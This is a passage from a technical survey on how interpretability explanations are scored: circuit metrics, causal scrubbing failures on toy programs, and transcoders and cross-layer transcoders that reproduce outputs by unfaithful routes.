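Suppose the gap is 4 in the full model and −4 in the fully ablated model, which gives the twin's answer. A circuit with a gap of 2 scores 0.75. A circuit with a gap of 0 scores 0.5, even though it makes the two answers equally likely. A circuit with a gap of 6 scores 1.25, perhaps because it omits components that reduce the gap.

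Is 1.25 better than 1? Mueller and colleagues reply that it depends on the aim, and they define two summary scores over circuits of all sizes:

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

Here $k$ is the share of the model's connections in the circuit. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) rewards any increase in $f$, so it is useful for finding the components that help the model. The circuit-model distance (CMD) penalises $f$ for being above or below 1, so it is useful for trying to explain everything the model does, including what it does badly.

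*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD can penalize a method for correctly identifying the components that work most strongly against the answer. The method puts these components in its small circuits, so $f$ drops and CMD gets worse. The objection is fair for small circuits, where a few such components can outweigh everything else. CPR has the opposite problem, because it rewards a method for leaving those components out even though the real model uses them.

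Circuit size has a large effect on both scores. Mueller and colleagues measure $f$ at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to 100%, and join the points with straight lines. Seven of the ten sizes are at or below 10%, but they cover only a tenth of the range of $k$. A method whose circuits score 0 up to 5% of the connections and 1 from 10% upwards would have a CMD of about 0.07. A method that scores 1 at every size except 50%, where it scores 1.3, would have a CMD of 0.12. The first method would rank higher, although only the second found small circuits that work, and small circuits are the ones a person could hope to understand.

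Measuring a circuit's size also requires a convention. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition based on the benchmark, explains that an included component counts as all its outgoing connections, and an included neuron within it counts as the corresponding fraction of them.

In the original comparison, the best circuit methods were attribution methods, which estimate how much each component affects the output, and mask optimisation methods, which learn which components to keep. A second part of the benchmark compares how well methods locate a given variable inside an activation vector. Distributed alignment search, a supervised method, did best, and SAE features did no better than ordinary neurons.

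Researchers were still using the benchmark in 2026. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses CMD to compare an attribution method called RelP with earlier methods on Llama 3.1, taking the earlier methods' results directly from Mueller and colleagues. Reusing those results is possible only because the benchmark fixes the prompts, their twins and the scores.

### Training on the score

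A standard SAE learns to reconstruct activations and gets no information about the model's output during training. Its loss recovered is therefore a partly independent check. End-to-end training removes that independence by running the rest of the model on the reconstruction and minimising

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where $p$ and $q$ are again the original and altered models' output distributions.

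*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun et al., 2024) introduced this approach and reported that its dictionaries preserved more of the model's performance with fewer features in total and per token, and were no harder to interpret. This gain makes sense if most of the variation in a layer's activations has no effect on the output, because a standard SAE still uses features to represent that variation, while an end-to-end SAE can ignore it.

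End-to-end training does not require an SAE's output to resemble the original activations, even in the ways that matter. Any vector that leads the later layers to the right output gets the same score, even if those layers compute it differently. To address this, Braun and colleagues trained a second version that also penalised differences in the later layers' activations. After end-to-end training, a low KL divergence mainly shows that the training worked. Evidence about the mechanism has to come from something the training did not target, such as the effect of an intervention.

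Mask optimisation raises the same concern for circuits, since it searches directly for the subset of components whose output matches best. The concern also applies, more weakly, when researchers keep whichever designs have the best curves, even if no single SAE is trained on the score. SAEBench describes an extreme case in which an SAE with an unlimited dictionary acts as a lookup table, using one feature at a time. It could reconstruct every activation perfectly with an L0 of 1, the best possible point on the plot, but we would learn nothing about the model from it.

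### Stronger claims that rest on the score

Some researchers use a high score to support a further conclusion about the model. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied language-model agents that keep notes between conversations. The agents write down facts, manage the notes by adding, updating or deleting them, and later read them to answer questions. For each operation, Mao and colleagues replaced the MLP layers with transcoders, zeroed the ten features that seemed most important, and compared the effect on the model's preferred answer with the effect of zeroing random features in the same layers.

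In the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, the difference was 0.259 for managing notes but only 0.004 for writing and 0.012 for reading, neither distinguishable from zero. At 4 billion parameters, writing and reading also had clear effects, at 0.697 and 0.374. Mao and colleagues concluded that small models can select what to do with a memory before they can reliably extract or use its content.

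The small model may still have circuits for content that its transcoders failed to show. Mao and colleagues say they can rule this out because the model with transcoders gave the same most likely next token as the original on 98.7% of prompts. With 50 prompts for each of the three operations, that is 148 out of 150.

The agreement shows that all the features together reproduce the output, but the finding is about only ten of them. If the transcoders spread the handling of content over hundreds of weak features, zeroing ten would have little effect even with perfect agreement. Something like this happened in the 8-billion-parameter model, where zeroing 100 features instead of ten raised the effect for writing from 0.224 to 0.358. A similar test on the smallest model would check this possibility directly.

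Two other results in the same work don't depend on the 98.7% figure and are better evidence against an artefact. The largest model used the same sparser variety of transcoder as the smallest, and its writing features had a clear effect. The pattern also appeared in a second model family, Gemma-3, with transcoders from another source.

Mazur and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from generated images. They replaced 32 MLP layers of the image generator with transcoders at once, without adding back any errors, and ran it on 512 prompts. Before the final conversion to pixels, the new images had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 with the originals, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. The objects and composition were mostly the same, and the differences were in fine detail. They inferred that the transcoders were "sufficiently faithful for circuit analysis".

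That is a lot to infer from similar pictures. The model's attention and 41 later blocks were left unchanged, and those blocks may have corrected some of the errors. A similarity of 0.78 is also hard to judge without knowing the similarity after ablating the same layers. The graphs that Mazur and colleagues built to explain individual features are more informative on this point. For features in the image stream, earlier features in the graph accounted for 46% of the signal and error terms for another 30%.

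The interventions by Mazur and colleagues provide the stronger support. The graphs indicated that the text stream supplies most of the signal in the first step and very little in the last, which a comparison of finished pictures couldn't have tested. Suppressing text features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of the images, while suppressing them during the last two never removed it.

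### What the scores are good for

The scores remain popular because measuring a change in loss takes only a few runs of the model over some text, requires no human judgement, and gives results that can be compared across stand-ins for the same part of the model. Other kinds of evidence take much more time. Dunefsky and colleagues had to inspect 100 features by hand for their blind comparison, and each of Mazur and colleagues' graphs took about 40 minutes on a high-end processor, before anyone had interpreted or tested it.

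A poor score is easier to interpret than a good one. If the only change to a model is replacing a layer's activations with a reconstruction, and the output gets worse, then the later layers must have depended on something the reconstruction lost or distorted. This inference is weaker for circuits, because the substituted activations outside the circuit can themselves make the output worse.

In the text stream at layer 6, the transcoders without the step number had about twice the error of the others, despite using slightly more features. The error was enough to show, without anyone interpreting a feature, that they lacked information they needed to imitate the layer sparsely.

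## Explanations tested on programs whose workings are known

Nobody has a complete and correct explanation of a language model to compare a proposed one against. For a small program written by a person, the program itself is the correct explanation, so researchers can write true and false explanations of it and see which score well. Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues did this in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023).

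Causal scrubbing, the method they examined, comes from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. It is a stricter test than splicing in a reconstruction because it intervenes at every intermediate step in an explanation.

### Causal scrubbing step by step

To state a hypothesis, researchers draw the model's computation as a graph whose nodes are intermediate results and whose arrows show which results are used to compute others. They then draw a simpler graph of what they think the model is doing and match each of its nodes to a node in the model's graph.

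*Causal scrubbing* uses the example of a model that receives three numbers and predicts whether a label is true or false. The hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, component B checks whether the second is, and component D combines the two checks with an OR. Under this hypothesis, the third number and component C are irrelevant.

If the hypothesis is right, two kinds of swap should do no harm. Researchers can replace A's activation on the numbers 5, 6, 7 with its activation on 8, 0, 4, since the first number is greater than 3 in both. They can also replace C's activation with the one from any input at all. The full procedure makes as many of these swaps at once as the hypothesis allows:

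1. Pick a reference input at random and note its label.
2. Start at the model's output and work backwards. For each component that the hypothesis names, pick a random input that agrees with the reference input on the feature the component is supposed to compute.
3. For the components that the hypothesis leaves out, pick an input entirely at random.
4. Do the same for whatever feeds into the named components, until only raw inputs are left.
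5. Run the model on this patchwork of inputs and compute the loss against the label of the reference input.

The scrubbed loss is the average over many repetitions. Researchers usually convert it to loss recovered, with the loss on shuffled labels as the zero point. More detailed hypotheses allow more swaps, which makes the test harder. In the test of one of Redwood's hypotheses, a single run combined up to 51 different inputs.

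Causal scrubbing checks only whether inputs that share a value of a feature are interchangeable at the component said to represent it, not how the component represents that feature. The Redwood researchers acknowledge that this is weaker than the claim most people have in mind when they propose an explanation, and that the method can't rule out every false explanation.

### Adding four digits

Scheurer and colleagues wrote a program that adds four digits in a fixed order. Given 4, 9, 6, 1, it computes 4 + 9 = 13, then 19, then 20. They tested 24 hypotheses about the program, one for each possible order of addition.

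All 24 orders give the same total, so comparing final outputs cannot distinguish them. Causal scrubbing can, because their intermediate results differ. The hypothesis that the program starts by adding the last two digits, 6 + 1 = 7, implies that its first intermediate result is interchangeable with the one from 2, 3, 5, 2, where the last two digits also add up to 7. But the program actually starts by adding the first two digits, so the swap changes the stored sum from 13 to 5, and the total falls from 20 to 12.

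The true hypothesis had a scrubbed loss of 0, measured as squared error. Exchanging the first two digits did not change the loss, because 4 + 9 and 9 + 4 give the same intermediate result. Other changes to the order raised the loss, and each additional step that the hypothesis got wrong raised it further. Shuffled labels gave a loss of 68.2, close to the theoretically expected 66 (twice the variance of the total).

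Here a score based on loss did track mechanistic faithfulness, even among explanations with identical outputs. The conditions were favourable because the hypotheses spelled out every intermediate step, and because the program never made a mistake, so any disturbance could only increase its loss. Scheurer and colleagues' other experiments show what happens when one of these conditions is missing.

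### A perfect score for the wrong steps

A second program received two numbers between 1 and 9, took the reciprocal of each, and checked whether the first reciprocal was smaller than the second. The hypothesis was that it checked whether the first number was larger. For positive numbers, the two checks always give the same answer. The scrubbed loss was 0, compared with 0.49 for random labels, even though the program never compared the two numbers directly.

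Some commenters on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* thought this was a matter of keeping careful track of what a hypothesis covers. The hypothesis had only one node, so it covered the result of the comparison but not the steps leading to it. Likewise, a single node for "sorts the list" can't distinguish quicksort from mergesort, but a hypothesis with separate nodes for quicksort's stages would fail on a program that used mergesort. Scheurer and colleagues agreed, and said their practical concern was that when there is an obvious way to compute something, people easily forget that the test never checked whether the model does it that way.

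Adding nodes wouldn't have revealed the program's use of reciprocals, however. Suppose the hypothesis also had a node for each of the two numbers, matched to the place where the program stores that number's reciprocal. Two inputs with the same first number also have the same first reciprocal, so every swap would leave the program's answer unchanged and the scrubbed loss would still be 0.

To expose the error, a researcher would have to insert a value that no swap produces. For example, they could run the program with a first number of 2 and again with 8, average the two stored values, and insert the average while the second number is 4. If the program stored the numbers themselves, the average would be 5 and the answer would be "larger". It actually stores 0.5 and 0.125, which average 0.3125. This is more than 1/4, so the answer is "not larger". Causal scrubbing excludes such tests because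 its developers wanted to use only activations that the model really produces. This prevents misleading results from strange activations, but it leaves some false explanations with a perfect score.

The two procedures would give different answers on some other inputs. Given −1 and 2, for example, the program would wrongly rank −1 as larger, because the reciprocal of −1 is less than the reciprocal of 2. Scheurer and colleagues therefore warn against taking more reassurance from an explanation than would be justified if the program were the most harmful one that fits it equally well.

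### Cancellation

The other failures are more serious, because the hypotheses are wrong about the outputs as well as the steps. In the simplest case, the task is to compute the XOR of two bits, but the program returns the first bit, so it is right on two of the four possible inputs. The false hypothesis is that it returns the second bit. Scrubbing therefore keeps the second bit and draws the first at random, which destroys the only information the program uses.

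The mean absolute error was 0.50 before scrubbing and 0.51 after it. Scheurer and colleagues attribute the difference to sampling and count the result as 100% of the loss recovered. Strictly speaking, the percentage is undefined, because random labels also gave an error of 0.50, leaving no gap to recover. But anyone who looked only at the loss would have accepted the hypothesis.

To compare cross-entropy loss and KL divergence, suppose the program instead outputs probabilities, 0.9 for the value of the first bit and 0.1 for the other value. Its loss is −ln 0.9 = 0.105 when it is right and −ln 0.1 = 2.303 when it is wrong. After scrubbing, the program is equally likely to be right or wrong on every input.

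| Input | Correct answer | Program's preferred answer | Loss before scrubbing | Average loss after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0.105 | 1.204 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 2.303 | 1.204 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.105 | 1.204 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 2.303 | 1.204 |
| Mean | | | 1.204 | 1.204 |

The loss on each input has changed a great deal, but the increases and decreases cancel out. KL divergence can't cancel in this way, because it is never negative. Half of the time the random first bit happens to match the real one, and the divergence is 0. The other half of the time the two probabilities change places, and the divergence is

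$$0.9 \ln \frac{0.9}{0.1} + 0.1 \ln \frac{0.1}{0.9} = 0.8 \ln 9 \approx 1.758$$

The mean is therefore 0.879 nats. Randomly shuffling the program's outputs among the inputs would give the same mean, so a KL score with that baseline would be 0%. KL divergence detects the false hypothesis about XOR but would not detect the one about reciprocals, where scrubbing leaves every output unchanged.

The program in the XOR example is no better than chance, but Scheurer and colleagues found the same effect in a program that does much better. It receives three digits and a final number that is either 1 or −1, and it should return the sum of all four, but it always adds 2 too many. The false hypothesis is that the final number has no effect. Scrubbing replaces a 1 with a −1 in a quarter of the runs, which reduces the error to 0, and a −1 with a 1 in another quarter, which increases it to 4. In the remaining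 half, the number doesn't change and the error stays at 2. The average error is therefore still 2.0, compared with 6.0 for random labels, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss.

This result depends on using absolute error. With squared error, the loss would rise from 4 to 6, and the hypothesis would recover about 96%. That score is arguably fair, since the final number accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the program's output. The XOR hypothesis is a worse failure because it gets the program's only input wrong.

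According to Scheurer and colleagues, cancellation occurs mainly when a model does badly at its task, because swaps can then improve it. More precisely, cancellation requires the model's confidence to differ from its accuracy. If its probabilities matched the true frequencies for each input, the change in cross-entropy loss would equal the KL divergence, and no swap could reduce the average loss.

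The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* describes a case where a false hypothesis makes a model look much better than it is. The model is asked for one bit of a scrambled number, which it can only guess. In easy rounds, a correct guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard rounds, a correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. Answering "I don't know" scores 0. The model guesses in easy rounds and declines in hard ones, earning an average of 0.25 points per round.

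The false hypothesis is that the model gives the correct answer in hard rounds. Scrubbing a hard round then means finding a replacement round with the same supposed output. Half of the time, the replacement is an easy round in which the model happened to guess that answer. The scrubbed model is right in half of the hard rounds and declines in the rest. Its average rises to about 2.6 points because the choice of replacements has given it the correct answers. A tenfold improvement is suspicious, but in a larger hypothesis the gain could hide the damage done by a mistake elsewhere.

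### Expected loss or KL divergence?

Redwood's researchers preferred the expected loss so that they wouldn't have to explain noise. Their account of superposition, where a model stores more features than it has neurons, illustrates this. When one neuron represents two variables, reading off either one picks up some interference from the other. A good explanation might be that the model computes each variable separately and tolerates the interference as random error. Scrubbing replaces the interference on each input with interference from another input. The average loss stays about the same, as the explanation implies, but the individual outputs change. Those changes would worsen the explanation's score under KL divergence, even though the explanation is correct.

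One critic of this choice imagined a network that has learned to compute sin(x) but is evaluated on data where the correct answer is always 0. If scrubbing changed the output to cos(x), the mean squared error over a full cycle would stay the same, so the hypothesis would recover 100% of the loss while describing a different function. A Redwood researcher replied that the measure should depend on the question, and that someone asking why the network computes sin(x) should measure how far the scrubbed output is from sin(x). In the researcher's view, cos(x) does explain why the network scores as poorly as it does on data where the answer is 0.

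Another disagreement was about circuits that affect individual outputs but not the average loss. Those who favoured expected loss wanted to understand why a model performs well, in the hope of predicting whether it will also perform well on new data. They saw a rule of thumb that helps on some inputs and hurts on others as just another source of noise. A commenter replied that a hypothesis that some neurons compute one function is wrong, and should score badly, if those neurons actually compute that function plus something else. Otherwise, they said, people could propose spurious explanations and dismiss the discrepancies as small random fluctuations.

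The commenter also pointed out that a circuit with no net effect on one set of data may be decisive on another. A leftover piece of memorisation might be harmless in testing but ruin the model's performance later, and a check for exceptions might prove essential. This reply is strong because it starts from the same aim of predicting the model's performance on new data. The superposition example still shows that a poor KL score doesn't prove an explanation false. Reporting both loss and KL would let readers see how much of the model's behaviour an explanation treats as noise.

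KL divergence also requires outputs that are probabilities. If the XOR program returned a plain 0 or 1, any change in its answer would make the divergence infinite. Scheurer and colleagues recommend a simple alternative, which Redwood's researchers had begun to use: looking at the change in loss on each input instead of the average.

A good score on loss or KL divergence doesn't guarantee that an explanation includes everything in the model. Redwood gives the example of a model that computes sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x) with three components. An explanation with a single sin(x) component matches the outputs exactly, but it omits the second sin(x) component and the −sin(x) component that cancels it.

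### A scrub tests one prediction

In a comment on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, one of the method's developers suggested thinking of the method as a way to derive a prediction from a hypothesis. The prediction is that making all the permitted swaps at once won't change the model's average loss. Some false hypotheses pass because their predictions are true. For example, the hypothesis that the XOR program returns its second bit predicts correctly that the average loss will stay the same. The developer regretted presenting causal scrubbing as a test of hypotheses instead of a source of strong predictions to compare with the facts.

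A failed prediction is more informative than a successful one. The swaps that a true hypothesis permits can't harm the model's performance, so if they do, the hypothesis is wrong or incomplete. Redwood's researchers used this to study induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the text. Their first hypothesis about how these heads work in a small language model recovered only 35% of the loss. This rose to 86% when they included more of the routes by which information reaches the heads, such as comparing three consecutive tokens instead of one.

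If a hypothesis is true, any selection of the permitted swaps is harmless, so researchers could also test it by looking for the selection that does the most damage. The *Causal scrubbing* appendix proposes an adversary who tries to change the score by adding claims to the hypothesis, each of which forbids some of the swaps.

In the XOR example, the program is always right when the second bit is 0 and always wrong when it is 1, so random swaps add errors in the first case and remove them in the second. An adversary could add the claim that the first bit matters whenever the second bit is 1. This rules out the swaps that remove errors and leaves the ones that add them. The program is then wrong on half of the inputs that end in 0 and all of those that end in 1, so its error rises from 0.5 to 0.75, which shows that the hypothesis is false.

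Scheurer and colleagues expect that looking for the worst case would deal with the cancellation in their examples, but suspect it would be less informative about how wrong a hypothesis is. It wouldn't help with the reciprocals, because none of the permitted swaps changes that program's output. Redwood's researchers also hadn't worked out how to combine two hypotheses that divide the same model in incompatible ways.

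### A trained network that checks parentheses

Redwood's researchers also applied causal scrubbing to a small transformer they had trained to decide whether a sequence of up to 40 parentheses is balanced. A person can write a simple algorithm for this task, but the network learned its own solution in training, so the researchers had no known correct explanation to compare theirs with. They hypothesized that two attention heads check whether the sequence starts with an opening parenthesis and contains equal numbers of both kinds, and that a third checks that, reading from right to left, the opening parentheses never outnumber the closing ones.

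This is the bracket classifier from the discussion of loss recovered, where the full hypothesis in *Causal scrubbing* scored 72% but did worse than a constant guess. Accuracy puts the two in the opposite order:

| | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.0003 | 100% | 99.99% |
| Constant 26% guess | 0.573 | 87% | 74% |
| Network scrubbed under the full hypothesis | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
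| Shuffled labels | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

The constant guess amounts to calling every sequence unbalanced, which is correct 74% of the time. The scrubbed network was correct 82% of the time, so the hypothesis preserved some information about which sequences are balanced.

Two intermediate results would have been easier to interpret with a known program. An early version of the hypothesis left out the check for an opening parenthesis at the start and recovered 88%. Adding the check raised this to 93%, but the researchers noted that they could not have told from the 88% alone that anything was missing. In the data, sequences with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses usually also start with an opening one, and causal scrubbing barely penalises an explanation that mixes up two closely correlated features.

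In the other result, the score rose from 77% to 84% when the researchers described the third head's input in more detail, although a more detailed hypothesis permits more swaps and would normally score lower. This head responds to signs of imbalance anywhere in the sequence. Drawing the parts of its input from different sequences diluted misleading signs of imbalance, so the scrubbed network made fewer mistakes. The researchers concluded that the higher score was not legitimate.

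A few months after publishing the method, one of its developers wrote that he had been wrong to think he knew how to interpret the percentages. He would have been inclined to accept an explanation that scored 95%, but he couldn't tell whether one that scored 50% was basically wrong or mostly right with some minor factors missing. He proposed using the score as a guide when searching for explanations, then judging the explanations by whether people could use them for something else, such as constructing inputs that make the model fail.

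## Replacement layers that reproduce outputs by another route

People wrote the hypotheses about the adding program and the XOR program by hand, but a transcoder is an explanation produced by training. The training objective rewards only accurate outputs and few active features, so it doesn't depend on how the original layer gets its results.

Olah thinks that researchers, himself included, underestimated how big a change it was to move from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE models representation, so if its features are understandable and add up to the activations, they accurately describe what is there, even if the description is awkward for tracing a computation. A transcoder models computation, and it can have understandable features and a low error on ordinary data yet get from input to output by steps that the layer never takes. Those steps may give different results on unusual inputs.

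Matching a model one layer at a time limits how far the replacement's steps can diverge from the model's. If one sorting program had to match another's memory after every operation, the two would probably have to be the same algorithm. A per-layer transcoder similarly has to match the model after each layer, with only one nonlinear step of its own. But a layer is a large enough step that the transcoder can still compute its output somewhat differently, and Olah built a small example of this. He describes the work as very preliminary and asks readers to treat its claims with low confidence.

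### A feature for one repeated data point

The layer in Olah's example receives a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each. It uses two neurons per number:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0, so the first neuron handles positive inputs and the second handles negative ones. In the training data, each number is either 0 or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns neurons almost identical to the layer's own.

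Olah then replaced a fraction of the training inputs with a single point, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$. The layer has no special treatment for $p$, but the transcoder learned a feature for it, which adds the following to the output:

$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(w\, p \cdot x - b)$$

The feature measures how closely the input resembles $p$ and, above a threshold, outputs $p$, which is correct because the absolute value of 1 is 1. Olah calls this a datapoint feature. It appeared even when only 5% of the inputs were copies of $p$. The transcoder still had features for the first three numbers, but their directions had rotated so that they no longer responded to $p$.

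This happens only with both repetition and sparsity pressure. The layer's own method needs three active features for $p$, one for each of its nonzero numbers, while a datapoint feature handles $p$ by itself. If $p$ makes up 5% of the data, the average number of active features falls by about 0.05 × 2 = 0.1. The training objective improves by this reduction multiplied by the weight of the sparsity penalty, but the rotated features also make errors on other inputs, which worsen it. The improvement is negligible if $p$ is not repeated and zero if there is no sparsity penalty. This fits Olah's experiments, in which he varied the amount of repetition and the weight of the sparsity penalty and found that their product determined whether datapoint features formed.

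The layer and the transcoder give different outputs as soon as the input moves away from $p$. Suppose $w$ is 2 and $b$ is 5, so the datapoint feature's activation on $p$ is 2 × 3 − 5 = 1 and the output is exactly right. If the first number in the input then falls from 1 to 0.9, the layer returns 0.9, 1 and 1. The datapoint feature's activation falls to 2 × 2.9 − 5 = 0.8, so the transcoder returns 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8 as long as the three ordinary features stay inactive. All three of its outputs change because the transcoder computes each one from all three inputs, while the layer computes each output only from its own input.

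A datapoint feature can be correct, since language models very likely memorise some texts and a transcoder should have features for them. But anyone who found this feature would conclude that the layer had memorised $p$, and the transcoder's accuracy on the training data would give them no reason to doubt it.

### Two steps turned into one

Cross-layer transcoders have more freedom to diverge, because their features can write to later layers directly. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates the result on a small network whose weights the researchers set by hand. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is +1 for true or −1 for false. It has two MLP layers and no attention. The first layer has four neurons:

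$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a - 1)$$
$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d - c - 1)$$

If a is true and b is false, $e$ is 1. If b is true and a is false, $f$ is 1. If they are equal, both are 0. The neurons $g$ and $h$ do the same for c and d. The second layer has one neuron, which combines the results:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$$

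| a, b, c, d | e, f, g, h | i |
|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| −1, 1, 1, −1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, −1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The researchers trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, but with enough sparsity pressure it never activated a second-layer feature. Instead, it used eight first-layer features as a lookup table. Four of them correspond to the four inputs that make the whole expression true, and they set the intermediate values and the final answer together. The other four detect that one of the XORs is false and cancel the corresponding intermediate values.

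In this CLT, the inputs determine the answer directly, without the intermediate values. In the real network, only the second-layer neuron can write the answer, and the answer depends just as much on the step between the layers. On the input 1, −1, 1, −1, deleting $e$ after the first layer leaves the second-layer neuron with 0 + 0 + 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, so the answer changes from true to false. The CLT would still answer true, because its first-layer features have already supplied that answer.

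The researchers also trained ordinary per-layer transcoders on the same network. These reconstructed it perfectly too, so reconstruction error couldn't have distinguished the right account from the wrong one. The per-layer transcoders gave the right one. As in the real network, their second-layer features took input only from $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ and were active only when both XORs were true.

CLTs have this freedom because several consecutive layers sometimes strengthen the same feature, which a per-layer transcoder then represents repeatedly. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found that per-layer transcoders produced a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, while the CLT reduced this path to features in the first layer. With the largest dictionaries, the average path from input to output was 2.3 steps for the CLT and 3.7 for per-layer transcoders.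 CLTs also did better on the usual measures of reconstruction error, sparsity and interpretability.

Shorter paths are easier to read, but they can leave out steps that the original model takes. In the per-layer version, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds then reinforce each other. The CLT's version shows none of this. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model also has this dynamic, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful in this case.

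Merging repeated copies of a feature is legitimate if the layers merely add to the same signal, but not if one layer computes something that a later layer transforms into something else. Researchers can tell these cases apart by breaking the connection between the two layers in the original model. The behaviour should persist if the layers only reinforce each other, but in the Boolean network it doesn't.

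### The price of an extra decoder

Deep computations usually need many more units when squeezed into one step, so one might expect training to favour the real intermediate steps. But the sparsity penalty applies to active features, and a large lookup table costs little if only a few entries are active at a time. Once a feature is active, letting it write to further layers adds very little to the penalty. In the version that Ameisen and colleagues use, each feature contributes

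$$\lambda \tanh\left(c\, \lVert W \rVert\, a\right)$$

where $a$ is the feature's activation, $c$ is a constant, and $W$ is a single long vector made by joining together all the vectors that the feature writes to different layers.

Suppose a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers. The joined vector has length √4 = 2, whereas four separate features, each writing to one layer, would have a total length of 4. The tanh function, which levels off at 1, makes the difference larger. If $c$ times $a$ is 1, a feature that writes to one layer has a penalty, in units of λ, of tanh 1 = 0.76. Writing to all four layers raises the penalty by 0.20, to tanh 2 = 0.96, while using four separate features raises it by 2.28, to 4 tanh 1 = 3.05.

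One proposed remedy is to add up the lengths of the separate vectors instead of taking the length of the joined one. A practitioner who tried something similar while training CLTs for Qwen 3 models saw little change in how active features were spread across the layers. The tanh function may explain this. In the example, the new rule would raise the penalty for the four-layer feature only from 0.96 to tanh 4, or 1.00, so writing to extra layers would still add very little to the penalty. Another proposal is to limit how far ahead a feature can write, for example to the next five layers. This would also reduce the compute needed for training, but a feature could still skip steps within its window, and the researchers had not tested the proposal.

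### If the outputs never differ

One critic of the Boolean example argued that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads people to make wrong predictions about new inputs. The critic asked for inputs on which the CLT and the network give different outputs, and suggested trying values other than +1 and −1, which should easily settle the question.

A one-step version of the calculation can act as a lookup table that matches the two-layer network on all 16 training inputs but fails just outside them. It has one unit for each of the four inputs that make the expression true, and its answer is the sum of the four units. The unit for 1, −1, 1, −1, for example, computes ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3), which is 1 on that input and 0 on the other fifteen. The other three units differ only in the signs of a, b, c and d. On the input 1, 1, 2, −1, the network's $g$ is 2 and its answer is 1, but all four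 units give 0.

The researchers welcomed the suggestion but replied that faithfulness is a stronger requirement than giving the right output on new inputs. Two models could both multiply any numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. They would give the same output for every input, but an explanation of how one works would be false of the other. The critic didn't want to argue about definitions and still cared only about wrong predictions.

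Each position makes sense for a different use. An explanation that describes the wrong method of multiplication works just as well for someone who only wants to forecast a model's outputs. But someone who wants to edit the model, or monitor an intermediate result for signs of trouble, needs that result to exist and to have the effects the explanation claims. In the Boolean network, a person relying on the CLT would expect deleting $e$ between the layers to change nothing, and would be wrong even on the original 16 inputs.

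### Signs of the same shortcut in language models

With only 16 inputs, a lookup table is unusually easy to learn. A language model has far too many possible inputs for a complete table, so its CLT may have to keep more of the real steps. The researchers therefore looked for signs of the shortcut in two language models.

Researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and a set of per-layer transcoders for GPT-2 small on 100 million tokens of web text, with about 10,000 features per layer and an average of 12 to 15 active. If CLTs move later computation into early features, the early layers should have more active features than the rest. The CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active features as its later layers, while the counts in the per-layer transcoders were similar across layers. The researchers trained the layers jointly in both cases, so joint training doesn't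 explain the difference.

One study used existing per-layer transcoders and an existing cross-layer transcoder (CLT) to trace which layers of Gemma 2 2B contributed to the model's preferred next token on several dozen prompts. The contributions built up steadily over the layers with the per-layer transcoders, but nearly all of them came from the first two layers with the CLT.

The theory predicts these results, but roughly the same results would appear if cross-layer transcoders were working as intended. A feature that persists through ten layers should appear only once, in the first of them, and this also concentrates features and contributions in early layers. The counts don't show how much of the concentration comes from merging duplicates and how much from skipping real steps.

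A more specific comparison uses the MIT licence, a standard text that permits people to "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell" software. Gemma 2 2B has memorised it and predicts "sell" with near certainty. In the per-layer transcoders, two groups of features appeared to produce this prediction together. One promotes any form of the word, such as "sold" or "selling". The other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them. On this account, the model adds a small memorised correction to its general knowledge of grammar.

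The CLT had no counterpart to the verb-list features. Its features for "sell" connected mostly to features in the first two layers, and these features either identified single tokens or were active nearly everywhere. A researcher using only the CLT would conclude that the model just looks up the memorised text.

The researchers tested the verb-list features on 20 new prompts with verb lists and 20 without. The features were active where expected in 11 of the prompts with lists and in none of those without. When the researchers pushed the model's activations moderately against these features, the prediction changed from "sell" to "selling". The verbs changed in the same way in a licence the researchers had made up, which the model can't have memorised. This is fairly good evidence that Gemma uses something like these features, and that the CLT missed them.

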